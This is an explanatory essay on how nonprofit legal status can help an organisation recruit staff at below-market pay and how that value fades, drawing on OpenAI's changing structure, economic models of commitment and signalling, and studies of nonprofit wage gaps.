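# Nonprofit status as a recruiting tool, and how its value fades

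## What nonprofit status is and the hiring problem it can solve

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Many hospitals, universities and theatres are nonprofits, as was OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it started in 2015. Most discussion of nonprofit status concerns taxes and donations, but it can also help with hiring. Some people will work at a nonprofit for less than a profit-seeking rival would pay them, so a young organisation with a public mission can sometimes hire experts it could not otherwise afford. The advantage tends to weaken once the organisation needs investors and starts to pay its staff in shares.

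The market for AI researchers in the 2010s shows why a new laboratory would want such an advantage. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported an estimate by the Canadian lab Element AI that only 22,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. Specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and the best-known names could make millions. Google and Facebook could pay this from their large, profitable businesses. A new laboratory was unlikely to outbid them, so it had to offer something else.

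A company can recruit by offering a mission, but a candidate who cares about the goal learns little from a mission statement, because any company can easily write one. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the stated missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three amount to benefiting humanity, although Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary profit-seeking company. The candidate also gives up pay from her first month, while management can revise the mission years later, when the offers she declined are gone.

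Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, described the worry in March 2019, the day after OpenAI announced that it was creating a profit-making arm with capped returns. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), which he published the following year, reports critics' doubts about what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards profit, and how anyone could know that a cap of 100 times the investment would not become 1,000 times. Irpan added that outsiders had no obligation to take OpenAI at its word. He did not oppose the change (his verdict was roughly "okay, let's see") and trusted OpenAI to do interesting research, but even he could see why its description of its own motives did not settle the matter. A job candidate with the same doubts would want an assurance that is harder to rewrite than a mission statement, and a legal form may provide one.

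### The bar on paying out profits

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the rule that defines nonprofits its usual name, the non-distribution constraint, which legally bars an organisation from paying profits to those who control it. He mainly explained why customers trust nonprofits when they cannot easily judge what they are buying, as with a nursing home or a hospital in an emergency. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Glaeser and Shleifer extended the argument to employees. Founders who cannot keep the profits for themselves have less to gain by going back on what they led people to expect.

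United States federal tax law has a similar rule. A charity that wants tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must not let any of its net earnings go to insiders for their private benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), the tax authority can revoke the exemption over any amount, and an insider is anyone with real control or influence, whatever their job title. The nonprofit legal form is still separate from the tax exemption. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was a nonprofit long before the country had an income tax.

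A nonprofit may make as much money as it can, as long as it keeps the surplus or spends it on its purpose. Many people think it must not make money, and this misunderstanding matters for hiring. Universities, for example, have retained income for centuries. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026).

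American law also allows nonprofits to pay high salaries, even above $1 million a year, as long as the pay is reasonable for the work. If a public charity pays an insider more than the services are worth, the insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if nobody corrects the overpayment in time. A manager who knowingly approved the overpayment can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. Under a 2017 tax law, the organisation must also pay a 21% tax on whatever it pays certain employees above $1 million a year.

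OpenAI paid its top researchers well even though it was a nonprofit. Its 2016 tax filing, which Metz reviewed, lists more than $1.9 million for its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, who did not join until March. Both figures include signing bonuses. (Under the 21% tax, which did not yet exist, a salary of $1.9 million could cost the employer about $190,000 extra.) Pay and benefits made up more than $7 million of the roughly $11 million that OpenAI spent in its first year.

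A nonprofit cannot give its staff a share of the profits. It has no stock, so it cannot offer stock options, and Metz noted that the OpenAI figures may for that reason understate what the same researchers could have earned elsewhere. This is a serious disadvantage for a new organisation, because start-ups that are short of cash usually pay partly in equity, meaning shares or rights like shares. Equity requires no cash today, and its value rises with the company's, with no fixed upper limit. A founder who chooses the nonprofit form to reassure candidates therefore gives up the usual means of competing with richer employers, and has to hope that candidates value the reassurance more.

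### Four ways to organise a mission

A founder with a public purpose can choose structures other than a pure nonprofit or an ordinary company. One is a nonprofit that owns or controls a business. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists some well-known cases: a foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, a charitable trust owns Rolex, and a trust is the sole shareholder of the *Guardian* newspaper's parent company. Another structure is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The table follows American law, using Delaware law for the public benefit corporation.

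| Legal form | Who can receive profits | Who can enforce the purpose | Can staff hold equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Nobody in control of it; the surplus stays with the purpose | The state attorney general; the tax authority, through the exemption | No |
| Nonprofit that controls a company | The company's shareholders; the nonprofit must use its own part for its purpose | The nonprofit's board, through its power over the company's directors; the attorney general, who oversees the nonprofit | Yes, in the company, if it issues shares to them |
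| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed | Yes |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Usually nobody; shareholders can enforce duties that protect their own interests | Yes |

The public benefit corporation is the easiest of these to misread because its name sounds charitable. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. But the public purpose gives those people no claim on the directors. A director's informed, disinterested decision meets the duty to balance if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but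 need only send the report to shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company's own public benefit corporation as "required to advance its stated mission", a stronger phrase than the statute's "balances".

The 2% threshold for suing is also hard for employees to meet. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion and 2% of it at about $10 billion. Few groups of employees could assemble that much stock. A stock-market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million in shares, and OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Even then, employees could sue only as shareholders, so someone who had joined for the mission and sold her shares could not.

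The value of a nonprofit's control over a company depends a good deal on whether the nonprofit's board is willing to use its power. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, traces this power to a special class of share that would leave the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. That is strong protection on paper, but Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Oversight is also weakened because nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the board they are supposed to oversee.

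State officials have exerted more visible pressure. OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's supervisory role. The Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, after a review of more than a year, the state's attorney general would not object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control. A candidate who relies on an employer's nonprofit status therefore relies partly on a state attorney general.

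A company can also use more than one of these legal forms. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque doubts that legal form matters much in the end, and argues that the leading AI companies all resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Hiring depends on how candidates expect companies to behave, but those expectations are hard to separate from actual behaviour for long. If candidates come to agree with Lévesque, the legal form will stop persuading them even though the law has not changed.

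### Mission, legal form and working conditions

A researcher who takes a lower salary at a nonprofit may have reasons besides its nonprofit status. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) offered several reasons to join. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and its legal form freed it from any need to generate a financial return. The founders wrote that they believed "the goal and the structure are right" and hoped this was what mattered most to the best people in the field. OpenAI also named Sutskever and other accomplished researchers and engineers, and promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

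An employer can have some of these attractions without the others. Google DeepMind has a mission statement and distinguished colleagues but is not a nonprofit. Rolex has a charitable owner, but presumably few watchmakers accept lower wages because of it. Colleagues can also be a draw by themselves. Chris Nicholson, who ran the start-up Skymind, told Metz that an employer who hires a star is also hiring "everyone they attract". Irpan thought that OpenAI drew people who expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) to arrive soon, because they saw its goal as urgent. That appeal comes from the mission and could work just as well at a company with shareholders.

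Suppose a researcher's best outside offer is $500,000 a year. She would join an ordinary company with the right mission, good colleagues and freedom to publish for as little as $400,000, and an otherwise identical nonprofit for as little as $350,000. Her pay sacrifice at the nonprofit, the difference between her best outside offer and the pay she accepts, is $150,000. The mission and working conditions account for $100,000 of that. The other $50,000 is the recruiting value of nonprofit status, meaning the largest pay sacrifice she would make for the status alone.

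If the ordinary company offers her shares that she values at $80,000 a year, it can hire her for $320,000 in cash, $30,000 less than the nonprofit would have to pay. The nonprofit form has made her harder to hire, even though she values it. If the shares were less promising and she valued them at $20,000 a year, the nonprofit would have the advantage again.

The subtraction is harder in practice, because the effects of the legal form and the mission interact. The more someone cares about the mission, the more they may care whether the law protects it. Employers also rarely change one thing at a time. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, OpenAI (2019) said that its day-to-day work was not changing, but the new arm also brought in "startup-like equity", so the episode is not a fair test of what the legal form was worth to staff. If people stayed, it may have been because the form had never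 mattered much to them, or because the equity made up for its loss.

OpenAI has had three legal forms:

- 2015: a nonprofit, which relies on donations and has no shareholders.
- 2019: a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and staff can earn up to a fixed multiple and the nonprofit owns the rest.
- 2025: a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation, after the recapitalisation that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced on 28 October.

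## How giving up profits makes a promise to staff believable

OpenAI's first recruits had to judge how a new organisation would behave years after they joined. Economists have long studied this kind of judgment, mostly to explain why nonprofits run so many schools, hospitals and nurseries. Glaeser and Shleifer published the simplest model in 2001. It works even when the founder is completely selfish, so nobody has to trust her good intentions.

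### A selfish founder's choice

The founder first chooses between a nonprofit and an ordinary company. She then sells a service to a customer who pays in advance, and she decides how good the service will be only after the sale. No contract can guarantee the quality because no court can verify it. A school, for instance, can collect the fees and then hire cheaper, less competent teachers. Glaeser and Shleifer also mention evidence that nursing homes run for profit gave patients more sedatives than nonprofit homes did, because drugs quieten people at little cost.

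Cutting quality saves the founder money but harms her in other ways, such as by damaging her reputation. In an ordinary company she keeps the whole saving as cash, but in a nonprofit she can only spend it on perks such as better offices, longer holidays or an easier working day. A dollar of perks is worth less to her than a dollar of cash, since she could spend the cash on the same perks or anything else.

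Suppose the owner of a nursing home could save $100,000 a year by cutting night staff, but would mind the damage to her reputation as much as losing $80,000. In an ordinary company, she makes the cut because she comes out $20,000 ahead. If she ran the same home as a nonprofit, she could take the savings only as perks. If she values a dollar of perks at 70 cents, the savings are worth $70,000 to her, which is less than the damage to her reputation, so she leaves the night staff alone.

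Families can predict before they pay whether a home will cut its night staff. Suppose they would together pay $1 million for a year of good care, which costs $800,000 to provide, but only $850,000 for a home with few night staff. They expect an ordinary company to make the cut, so it takes in $850,000 and spends $700,000. Its owner keeps $150,000, but she is only $70,000 better off after the damage to her reputation. If she runs a nonprofit instead, it takes in $1 million and spends $800,000, and she values the perks from its $200,000 surplus at $140,000. She chooses the nonprofit out of self-interest, because families will pay more to someone who has less to gain by letting them down.

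Glaeser and Shleifer treat quality as a sliding scale. Let c(q) be the cost of providing quality q, b the non-cash cost to the founder of each unit of quality she withholds, and d the value she puts on a dollar of perks (0.7 in the example). In an ordinary company she raises quality until the next unit would cost her b in cash, so c′(q) = b. In a nonprofit each dollar she spends on quality would otherwise have bought perks worth only d, so she continues until d·c′(q) = b. Each further unit of quality costs more than the one before, which means that the nonprofit's quality, qN, ends up above the company's, qF. If customers will pay m for an extra unit of quality, the founder prefers the nonprofit when

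(b + m)(qN − qF) − [c(qN) − c(qF)] > (1 − d) × the nonprofit's surplus.

The left side is what she gains by committing herself to the higher quality, and the right side is what she loses by taking the surplus in perks. The nonprofit form suits services where customers care a great deal about quality but cannot specify it in a contract. It becomes less attractive to a founder as the business becomes more lucrative. If the families would pay an extra $300,000 for either standard of care, the ordinary company would be worth $370,000 to the owner and the nonprofit $350,000, so she would choose the company.

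### From customers to employees

The same reasoning applies wherever breaking an understanding would hurt the other side, make the founder money, and leave her worse off in some way other than financially. These conditions can hold between a founder and her employees. Suppose ten researchers each accept $15,000 a year less because they expect a laboratory to keep to its purpose. Its founder gains the same $150,000 that the nursing home gained from the families, and the calculation gives the same result.

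Glaeser and Shleifer had in mind employees who have tied themselves to one workplace. Actors in a repertory company invest years in it and worry that it will underpay or fire them. A professor in a city with only one university of its standing has few other places to go if the university underpays her. Doctors may prefer a nonprofit hospital because it is more likely to spend its surplus on their wages and research. This fits a study that Glaeser and Shleifer cite, in which Hassett and Hubbard found that nonprofit hospitals that spent a relatively high share of their revenue on wages were less likely to convert to for-profit status.

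They also point out that competition among employers can protect workers. A worker whose skills many employers want can leave, so she has less need of a nonprofit's protection. AI researchers in the 2010s were in that position, but the argument still applies to them because a good outside offer protects only a researcher's future pay. If she accepted a lower salary for the sake of a mission, she has paid in advance, as the families did, and her main worry is what the employer will do with her work.

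### Working harder when no owner keeps the gain

An employer's legal form may also affect how hard people work. The economist Patrick Francois has studied labour donation, which includes volunteering and working for less than one could earn elsewhere. A nurse, for example, might stay an extra hour each evening because she wants her patients to have better care. The owner of a for-profit hospital can respond by cutting an hour of paid nursing. The patients are no better off, the owner keeps the wages, and the nurse has little reason to stay late again. The manager of a nonprofit gains much less from such a cut. Francois (2003), in *Not-For-Profit Provision of Public Services*, argued that people who care about a service put in extra effort only if they believe it will change what the public receives, and that nonprofit status can give them this belief. Francois (2001), in *Employee Care and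 the Role of Nonprofit Organizations*, had concluded that nonprofits can motivate such staff at lower cost than profit-maximising firms.

His first paper on the subject, in 2000, was about the public sector. Ghatak and Mueller (2010), in *Thanks for nothing?*, explain its mechanism and apply it to cases such as a research project. A research assistant and the head of her laboratory both want the project to succeed. The assistant acts first, and if she slacks, the head can still rescue the project. Suppose the rescue would take effort equivalent to $60,000, he values success for its own sake at $30,000, and the project would earn $50,000 (the figures are again invented). If he keeps all the earnings, a rescue is worth $80,000 to him, so he will step in, and the assistant knows this. Since the project will succeed even if she slacks, he has to pay her enough to make her afraid of losing the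 job. If a nonprofit form lets him enjoy only half the earnings, a rescue is worth $55,000 to him, so he won't step in. Success then depends on the assistant, who will work properly for a lower wage.

In Francois's 2000 model, even an organisation without an owner pays staff more than the minimum that would make the job worthwhile, but it can pay a smaller premium than an organisation with one. The model explains why two employers might pay differently for the same effort, but not directly why anyone would turn down a better offer. Ghatak and Mueller doubt that the arrangement can survive where employers have to compete for motivated workers.

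There is some evidence that nonprofit staff do give extra effort. *How important is pro-social behaviour in the delivery of public services?* (Gregg, Grout and colleagues, 2011) found that workers in services such as health, social care and education were significantly more likely to do unpaid overtime in the nonprofit sector than in the for-profit sector, even after allowing for differences between the people and their jobs. This is consistent with labour donation, although the same pattern could arise if generous people preferred to work at nonprofits.

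Someone who takes a low-paid job to improve the world may suspect that her sacrifice achieves nothing, because an equally committed person would do the job just as well if she refused it. Francois's later paper *Making a Difference* compares this problem with choosing the head of a university department. Most academics would rather leave the job to a colleague, but some will volunteer if they fear that it might otherwise go to someone who would do it badly or for selfish reasons. That fear is reasonable only when nobody can fully monitor the work, because anyone under tight supervision would do the same things. A large pay rise could make matters worse by attracting people who mainly want the money, so low pay can improve the pool of applicants as well as save money. A for-profit employer with a convincing mission could benefit too, because this result does not depend on legal form.

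### Matching people to missions

People who care about their work also disagree about how to do it. Teachers, for example, favour different curriculums, and doctors favour different treatments. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models a labour market in which workers and employers pair up by mission. Employers in the model cannot observe effort, so they pay a bonus for success. A worker who wants the project to succeed for its own sake needs a smaller bonus.

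*Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak, 2026) presents a short version of the algebra. Success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker's effort e is the probability of success. Effort costs her e²/2. If she gets a bonus b for success and values success itself at v, she chooses e = b + v. The employer's best bonus is then (1 − v)/2. A worker with no interest in the mission gets a bonus of 0.5 and exerts effort of 0.5. One who values success at 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.3 and exerts effort of 0.7, so a well-matched employer gets more work for less money.

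That calculation assumes that the worker has no attractive alternative. When rivals are bidding for her, the employer has to offer a package as good as theirs and can reduce the bonus only by v. She then works no harder than an unmotivated worker with the same outside option, and the employer benefits from her motivation only through lower pay. AI researchers with large outside offers are closer to this second case. When profit-seeking firms become more productive and can pay more, mission-driven employers must therefore raise their pay too.

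Such sorting can also matter at for-profit companies, and Besley and Ghatak give the example of the Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer with published ethical commitments. They follow Glaeser and Shleifer in arguing that nonprofit status would make no difference if an employer could write its mission into an enforceable contract. Nonprofit status matters because an employer can hire people for one mission and then drift towards another, which makes recruitment harder and demoralises existing staff who did not expect the change. An employer can choose nonprofit status to rule out in advance some of the missions its staff would dislike. How believable that choice is remains unsettled, and Ghatak still lists the credibility of an organisation's commitment to its mission among the field's open questions.

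### Commitment and signal

Nonprofit status might reassure a job candidate in two ways. It could be a credible commitment, which in Glaeser and Shleifer's model makes even a selfish founder behave better later. Choosing it may also signal what sort of person the founder already is.

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, introduced the theory of signals, using education as its example. A degree can persuade employers that someone is able, even if the course taught her nothing, as long as less able people would find the degree too much trouble to get. Suppose two founders each expect a company to earn them $10 million, and each would gain the equivalent of $4 million from the idealistic staff a nonprofit would attract. The first wants the money for herself and values the perks she could take instead at 30 cents on the dollar. Giving up the profits would cost her $7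 million, so she starts an ordinary company. The second would have put nearly all the money back into the mission, so giving up the profits costs her only $1 million. She starts a nonprofit, and a candidate who knows these facts can infer that she cares about the mission.

The inference fails if the founders expect profits of only $2 million. The selfish founder would then lose $1.4 million by choosing the nonprofit form but gain $4 million from cheaper staff, so both founders would choose it. A candidate therefore learns little when a founder gives up small expected profits. She also learns only about the founder's interest in money, because a founder who mainly wants fame, or control over an important technology, can give up profits with little effect on those ambitions.

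The difference between commitment and signal matters when the leadership changes. Legal limits on profit also bind the founder's successors, but the founder's choice of form reveals nothing about the successors' motives. Someone whose motives are already obvious needs neither the commitment nor the signal. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a for-profit firm and still assured everyone that she would care for the poor. Ghatak similarly says in his lecture that the bar on distributing profits is essential only if the people in charge are self-interested.

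Vlassopoulos, who modelled why people volunteer for nonprofits, found that the commitment works only if the people providing a service care about the level of service. In the nursing-home example, an owner who did not mind harming her patients or her reputation would cut the night staff under any legal form, because even $70,000 worth of perks would be a gain.

Nonprofit status is a weak commitment if the founder can undo it cheaply. Suppose the nursing-home owner can collect the families' money, cut the night staff, and then convert to an ordinary company for $10,000 in legal fees. She pockets $90,000, which outweighs the $80,000 damage to her reputation. Conversion has to cost her more than $20,000 before the families can rely on the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer noted that American hospitals did convert, but that legal restrictions on what a converted firm could do with the profits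 made nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment".

Nonprofit status also stops being a reliable signal if converting to a for-profit is cheap. The selfish founder who expects $10 million in profit can start a nonprofit, hire idealists for lower pay, and convert when the profit arrives. She risks only the cost of converting, so choosing nonprofit status no longer distinguishes her from the founder who cares.

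### What the status is worth to one candidate

A simple rule puts a rough value on all this. It is an illustration and not a published result:

recruiting value = θ(pN − pF)

Here θ is the most yearly pay a candidate would give up for work that truly serves the mission. She believes the nonprofit will stay true to the mission with probability pN, and that an otherwise identical for-profit rival will do so with probability pF. Suppose θ is $400,000, pN is 0.9 and pF is 0.2. She would give up as much as $360,000 a year to work at the nonprofit and $80,000 a year to work at the rival. The $280,000 difference is the recruiting value of the nonprofit's status.

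The result depends on the gap between the two chances, so a candidate who trusts both employers equally, whether a lot or a little, puts no value on nonprofit status, even if she cares intensely about the mission. The researcher in an earlier example would give up $50,000 for nonprofit status alone. If her θ were also $400,000, she would be seeing a gap of only 12.5 percentage points between the employers.

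A for-profit rival can narrow the gap by earning trust in other ways. Ghatak and Mueller report that when Vlassopoulos added reputation to Glaeser and Shleifer's framework, the for-profit could do better than the nonprofit. The value of θ can also be lower than a candidate's enthusiasm suggests. Francois's argument implies that a candidate who cares only about results should sacrifice very little for a job if she believes someone equally good would otherwise take it.

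The rule can also be used to calculate how much recruiting value an employer loses when its nonprofit status is reversible. Suppose the candidate thinks there is a 30% chance that the nonprofit will soon convert, and that after converting it would be no more trustworthy than the rival. Her overall estimate of pN falls from 0.9 to 0.69, and the recruiting value falls by exactly 30%, from $280,000 to $196,000, even though the organisation's current legal form hasn't changed.

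The rule simplifies real candidates' decisions by assuming that an employer either serves the mission or does not, that a candidate gets nothing she values from an employer that strays from it, and that she does not mind risk. It also uses her own estimates, which may be wrong, so a nonprofit with a good reputation and a weak board could recruit very well for some years.

### Salaries, perks and weak boards

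The argument relies on perks being a poor substitute for cash. In the nursing-home example, if the owner values a dollar of perks at 70 cents, the nonprofit form changes her decision only when the night-staff cut would save between $80,000 and about $114,000. If the saving were smaller, the owner of an ordinary company wouldn't make the cut either, and if it were larger, even the nonprofit's owner would. If she valued a dollar of perks at only 20 cents, the upper limit would rise to $400,000.

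The most obvious way for an owner to get round the bar on profits is to pay herself a high salary, because salary is cash. If she could take the whole saving this way, the nonprofit form would not restrain her. American tax law penalises excessive pay but, as OpenAI's early salaries showed, still allows generous amounts. Ghatak and Mueller add that salary is an imperfect loophole, because a manager who fixes a high salary in advance can capture a predictable surplus but not profits that turn out higher than expected. Nonprofits seem to tie pay less closely to results than for-profit firms. The economist Patrick Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, cites a study by Ballou and Weisbrod which found that chief executives of nonprofit hospitals received more of their pay as salary, and less as bonuses, than those of for-profit hospitals.

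A nonprofit also needs someone, usually the board, to stop managers from spending the surplus on themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the best directors are people who cannot enjoy the perks or have no interest in them, and ideally donors, who have their own money at stake. They suggest that this may be why religious groups that restrict consumption run so many schools and hospitals. A board of the founder's friends would offer much less protection. A job candidate usually knows whether an employer is a nonprofit but may find it much harder to tell how independent its directors are.

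Studies of how nonprofits treat their customers suggest that nonprofit status often changes behaviour. Warren describes research by Bubb and Kaufman, who found that credit unions (nonprofit lenders) charged lower credit card penalty fees than for-profit banks, but higher upfront prices. Jill Horwitz found that nonprofit hospitals were much likelier than for-profit ones to offer services that consistently lose money, such as emergency psychiatric care. These findings support the argument about staff only indirectly, since borrowers and patients are not employees. Ghatak cites less encouraging evidence from Mark Duggan, who found that nonprofit hospitals in California shifted towards more profitable patients after a change in public health funding.

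Warren also finds that nonprofits behave more like for-profit firms when their finances worsen. A manager with a comfortable surplus may have little use for another dollar, but one struggling to pay the bills needs it almost as badly as a company's owner does, because the organisation may close without it. A job candidate may therefore learn as much about pN from a nonprofit's finances as from its charter.

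## What pay studies show about mission and nonprofit status

Economists have tried since the 1970s to measure how much pay people give up to work for nonprofits. Comparing average wages doesn't measure this well, because nonprofits and for-profit firms hire different people. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), an article from the US Department of Labor, reports that American nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13% more per hour than for-profit workers between 1994 and 2022. But they also had more schooling, an average of 15.5 years against 13.8 by the end of the period. After adjusting for education, occupation, region and other characteristics, the article estimates that nonprofit workers earned 4 to 7% less. Much of the disagreement among economists is about what else to adjust for.

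### Lawyers who took the lower salary

Law is a useful test because lawyers can sell much the same skills to a commercial firm or to a nonprofit that represents the poor. Weisbrod (1980), in *Wage Differentials Between the Private For-Profit and Non-Profit Sectors*, used a national survey from 1973 and 1974 that included 786 lawyers at private firms and 62 at nonprofit "public interest" firms. He estimated how private firms rewarded experience, class rank and other characteristics, then predicted what each public interest lawyer could have earned at one. The public interest lawyers earned an average of $21,077 a year, about 31% less than the predicted average of $30,766. Weisbrod published a later version in 1983, and economists who cite it put the gap at 20 to 25%.

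These lawyers seem to have been qualified for better jobs. About 73% had finished in the top quarter of their law school class, compared with 59% of the private lawyers. They also seemed to know how much income they were giving up. When asked how much higher their incomes would be if they had never done public interest work, they answered 43% on average, close to Weisbrod's own estimate of 46%. Of those who thought they had lost money, 97% said it was worth it. Few made up the loss later by moving to a private firm. Of 37 who had recently left public interest work, only 19% went into private practice, while most chose teaching, government or legal rights work.

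Weisbrod also estimated that an extra $10,000 a year for private practice, nearly half a public interest salary, raised the chance that a lawyer worked there by only 2.3 percentage points. By the same estimates, left-of-centre political views mattered about as much as a $36,000 difference in pay.

The economist John Goddeeris re-examined the survey in 1988 and reached the opposite conclusion. *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector* (Ruhm and Borkoski, 2000) reports his finding that public interest lawyers earned 37% less but would have earned no more in private firms. Lawyers who prefer public interest work may be less good at commercial law, or less interested in it, in ways that grades do not capture. Goddeeris tried to correct for this with facts such as a lawyer's political activity and the size of the community. He had to assume that these affected the choice of job but not pay, which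 is doubtful if, for example, commercial clients avoid radical lawyers.

One difficulty with Weisbrod's method is that it also implies that the private lawyers would have earned more at public interest firms. He interpreted this to mean that they too were accepting lower pay for a job that suited their politics. It could equally mean that data on 62 lawyers with an average of six and a half years' experience do not reliably predict what a more experienced group would earn.

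### Comparisons across the whole economy

Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, estimated that nonprofit managers and professionals earned about 20% less than their for-profit counterparts, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. The larger gap for managers and professionals would make sense if they had more influence over the mission and so cared more about it. Government surveys at the time did not record whether an employer was a nonprofit, so Preston counted people as nonprofit workers if at least two-thirds of private employees in their industry worked for nonprofits (Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston, 2017, *Nonprofit Wages*), which means her estimates partly compare industries with each other.

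Starting in 1990, the census asked workers directly whether their employer was a nonprofit. *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential* (Leete, 2001) used census records on 4.1 million private employees and found that, across the economy, nonprofit workers earned the same as similar for-profit workers or slightly more. Particular industries and occupations still had significant gaps in both directions.

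Ruhm and Borkoski found that the pay gap between nonprofit and for-profit workers depends heavily on which workers are compared. They studied about 300,000 workers aged 25 to 55, surveyed between 1994 and 1998. Nonprofit employees earned 11% less per week than for-profit employees of the same age, sex, education and other characteristics. The gap almost disappeared when the economists also accounted for whether people worked in any of seven industries, such as hospitals or social services. Those industries made up 89% of nonprofit jobs but only 26% of all jobs.

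Suppose social service agencies pay $30,000 a year and insurers pay $40,000, whether they are nonprofit or for-profit. If 80% of nonprofit staff and 20% of for-profit staff work in social services, and the rest work in insurance, average pay is $32,000 in nonprofits and $38,000 in for-profit firms. Nonprofit staff earn 16% less on average, even though nonprofits and for-profit firms in the same industry pay the same.

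Ruhm and Borkoski suggest that people in these industries may still accept low pay to care for the sick or the poor, and may care more about the service than the type of employer. A nurse might then take the same modest wage from a company as from a charity. Comparing people within an industry removes much of the effect of mission and leaves something closer to the effect of nonprofit status. This is the right comparison for measuring recruiting value, and the effect it finds is close to zero on average.

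Even a finding of no pay difference is hard to interpret, because nonprofits may have reasons to pay more as well as less. Their managers cannot keep what they save on wages, so they may be more generous, and they may also want better staff. Preston found in an earlier study that federally regulated nonprofit nurseries paid 5 to 10% more than for-profit ones. Managers' generosity can cancel out the lower pay that some workers may accept out of idealism.

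The 4 to 7% gap in *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* does not necessarily contradict this, even though the paper allows for industry, because it uses only 21 broad industries. One of these, "other professional services", puts churches and campaign groups together with profit-seeking firms. Very fine categories, however, can leave little to compare. Leete used as many as 20,000 combinations of industry and occupation, and Ruhm and Borkoski warn that many of these contain almost entirely one kind of employer.

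### Following people who change jobs

Economists can avoid some of these problems by following people who move between the two sectors. Someone's education, talent and drive are much the same a few months before and after a move, so a change in pay is better evidence of the employer's effect. Ruhm and Borkoski found that weekly pay rose by about 4% when people left a nonprofit for a for-profit firm, and fell by about 2% when they moved the other way. The second figure may be too small because people are more likely to move to a nonprofit when it makes them an unusually good offer. Hirsch and colleagues did the same kind of analysis with surveys up to 2015 and found no substantial loss of pay for either men or women.

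Johnston and Johnston (2020), in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move*, used much better data. They had tax and earnings records for the whole of Florida from 2003 to 2012, which included about 178,000 moves between sectors. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average than for-profit workers, but the same person earned only about 1% less at a nonprofit. They attribute the other four-fifths of the gap to differences between the people in the two sectors.

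That small average conceals large differences between industries.

| Industry in Florida | Average nonprofit pay compared with for-profit pay | Effect on the same person's pay of working for a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 40% lower | 13% lower |
| Banking and credit | 35% lower | 3% lower |
| Outpatient health care | 13% lower | 4% higher |
| Education | 3% higher | 2% lower |
| Hospitals | 2% higher | No clear difference |
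| Nursing homes | 2% higher | No clear difference |
| Childcare | 22% higher | 5% higher |

The figure for law suggests that Weisbrod and Goddeeris were both partly right. Most of the raw difference in pay came from differences in the people and their jobs, but a lawyer who went to work for a nonprofit still took a cut. People also earned about 10% less at religious organisations and 5% less at civic ones. In these traditional charities the loss shrank over time, and Johnston and Johnston extend the trend to predict that it would vanish early in the fourth year. Some of the pay cut that staff accept on joining may therefore end once they become hard to replace.

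The pay gap also varied with the economy. In 2005, before the financial crisis, the same person earned about 6.5% less at a nonprofit than at a for-profit. From 2009 to 2012, nonprofits paid 2 to 3% more, perhaps because they had savings to draw on. A nonprofit that recruits while its for-profit rivals are booming, as AI laboratories do, is more likely to pay less than they do, as nonprofits did in 2005.

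High earners gave up more pay when they moved to a nonprofit. The loss was 10% at the 95th percentile of previous pay and 7.5% at the 99th, while people in the lowest-paid quarter gained slightly. Johnston and Johnston suggest that senior staff may value their influence over a nonprofit's direction. They also suggest that nonprofits hold down top salaries because they fear the tax penalties for excessive pay. If so, some of the gap would reflect that fear rather than managers' willingness to accept less.

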